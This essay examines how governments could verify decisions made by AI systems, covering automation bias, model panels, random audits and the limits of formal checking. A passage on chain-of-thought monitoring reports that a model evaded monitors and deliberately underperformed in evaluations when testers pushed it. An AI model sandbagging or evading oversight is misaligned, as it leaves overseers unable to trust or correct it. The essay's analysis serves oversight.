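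### Officials who trust the machine

Experiments give reasons to doubt that review by a human official is an independent check on what an AI proposes, though many governments would offer it as a safeguard. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer that usually alerted them to important events. When it failed to do so, they caught about 59% of the events, while students without a computer caught 97% from the same gauge readings.

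Training helps people find an AI's errors, but even experienced people miss many of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for breast scans and told them that the suggestions came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated about 82% and 45% correctly.

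People do not always defer to automated systems. *Algorithm Aversion* (Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes often refused to use it, even when it had done better than a person. An official might therefore trust a system too much until its first public failure and too little afterward. His signature would not be good evidence in either period that a particular decision was right.

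Reviewers in a busy ministry would have less time than the radiologists and more persuasive text to read. The models' answers to Manrique and colleagues' legal questions were generally relevant, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual agreement with the experts' answers. The models that stuck most closely to the question tended to be less accurate. Only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct. An official who judged these answers by how relevant they sounded would approve many wrong ones. About a third of the Colombian judicial employees who responded to a survey had already used AI.

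An official could decide each case before he sees the AI's answer, so that it doesn't influence him, but he would then be doing all the work the state bought the AI to do. He could instead do this for a small random sample of the cases.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and AI companies use other programs to monitor it. No ruler ever had such a record of a governor's thinking. The chain of thought could reveal a bad motive or a false assumption behind a decision that looked normal.

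In September 2026 this record became less useful for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

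These results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign of coded messages hidden in ordinary text, and it says Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. But if those flags depended partly on the written reasoning, a model that revealed less would also have received fewer flags. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

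Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly and so can do more computation before it produces any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They fear that if other companies take the method further, people may eventually be unable to read any of a model's reasoning steps.

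This loss matters less when someone can check the result. A tax office that can compare a bill with a payslip does not need to know how the model reached the figure. When nobody can check the result, the only evidence available may be the model's own account of its reasoning.

### Checks that do not depend on the system

Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more varied. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The accuracy of its majority verdicts on one set of questions rose from 90% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right on 93.3% of the same questions, so the most varied panel is not always the most accurate.

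A ministry could also treat disagreement between models as a warning instead of counting their votes. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions and all were wrong on five. If a ministry had sent the other 205 to good lawyers, it would have missed at most five errors, but the lawyers would have had to answer two-thirds of the questions. A smaller panel of models would cost less but miss more errors. Adding a different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized decision model.

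Human decisions on randomly chosen cases would provide a better benchmark. Suppose a benefits system refuses 12% of claims, and the ministry gives 1,000 random claims to officials who cannot see the system's decisions. If they refuse 8%, the gap is too large to be explained by which claims happened to be chosen. The officials may be too generous, so the ministry would still have to investigate the claims on which they and the system disagreed. Reviewing random claims would also keep some officials in practice, so the ministry would have staff who understood the work if the AI failed.

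The people in such a trial need their own access to the facts. If they read only the AI's summaries, they will miss whatever it left out. Records made independently of the system can provide this access, as measurements from satellites and foreign consulates did for China's air pollution. A state could let AI systems collect payslips, photographs and letters, as long as employers and citizens kept the originals.

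Appeals cost the state little until someone uses them. They reveal errors that hurt people who know they have been wronged, but nobody appeals an overpayment, and few people appeal over a benefit they were never told about. An appeal is also of little use if the office that hears it uses a similar model. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms chose at random, almost everyone got an interview, but when the firms used different AI models, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them may have been bad candidates, but a good candidate rejected by all 20 firms would have had trouble persuading anyone that every firm was mistaken.

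These audits would not need a large staff by the standards of an empire. If auditors made 3,000 checks a year on each of 50 kinds of decision and spent four hours on each check, the work would take 600,000 hours a year, or about 350 full-time employees. It would be harder to keep those employees independent of a minister who did not want to hear their findings.

### A proof, a benefits decision and a war warning

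Some work needs almost no human checking. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language, and a small program can check that each step follows from the rules. The check works even if the author is dishonest or impossible to understand. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended and that the checking program is sound, but both tasks usually take much less work than following the proof.

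Software can check only part of a benefits decision. It can check the arithmetic, the dates and whether the system applied the right rule to the recorded facts. It cannot check from the file whether a woman lives with her former husband, so someone has to ask her or her neighbors. The law may also require a judgment, such as whether a man has made a reasonable effort to find work. Two honest officials can disagree about that, so an auditor can at most say that a system is stricter than most people would be.

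A war warning is harder to check. Suppose an AI system reports that a neighboring state will attack in the spring, the ruler sends his army to the border, and no attack comes. Either the army deterred the neighbor or the warning was false, and the ruler cannot observe what would have happened without the army. He could check the system's smaller forecasts, such as those of troop movements, to see whether events it gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. That would be useful, but a system can be reliable about ordinary troop movements and still be wrong about the rare decision to go to war.

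Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this difficulty would spread to most of government if AI became far more capable than its overseers. A legislature can check a central bank by reading its minutes, questioning its governor or replacing him, and if one check is weak the others may still work. But each check depends on legislators being able to judge how well the bank is doing. If they lost that ability, they would share the same errors and all the checks would fail together.

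Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. Wisconsin's courts met the first problem when they used a program to estimate whether offenders would commit new crimes, because its developer kept the method as a trade secret. A state could refuse to buy such a product, but it has no comparable remedy for reasoning that people cannot follow. The formal proof shows, however, that overseers do not have to follow the reasoning if they can test the result. Legislators, for example, can see whether prices are rising without understanding the bank's models. Rost's argument is therefore most convincing where a result is hard to measure or where, as with the war warning, the action changes what would have happened.

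| Error | What could reveal it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A false step in a formal proof | A checking program | Almost none |
| A wrong sum in a pension | Recalculation from the wage record | Cheap |
| A wrong income for one fortnight | A payslip or a call to the employer | Hours per case |
| A fault in one case in 1,000 | About 3,000 independent checks | Expensive |
| A misreading common to all available models | People who decide the same cases without seeing the AI's answer | Expensive, and impossible if nobody can still do the work |
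| A false entry where the system keeps the only record | Nothing, until the harm exposes it | Undetectable before then |
| A false war warning that the ruler acted on | Perhaps the other side's archives, decades later | Undetectable when it matters |

The state can find most errors in everyday administration if it spends money on checking. They become undetectable only if it gives up the payslips, inspectors or practiced officials that could reveal them, and it would be most tempted to do so after several years in which audits had found almost nothing. The war warning is different because no amount of spending would let the state check it in time. Rulers have never been able to check such warnings from human advisers properly either, but advisers with different sources sometimes disagree before the army marches.
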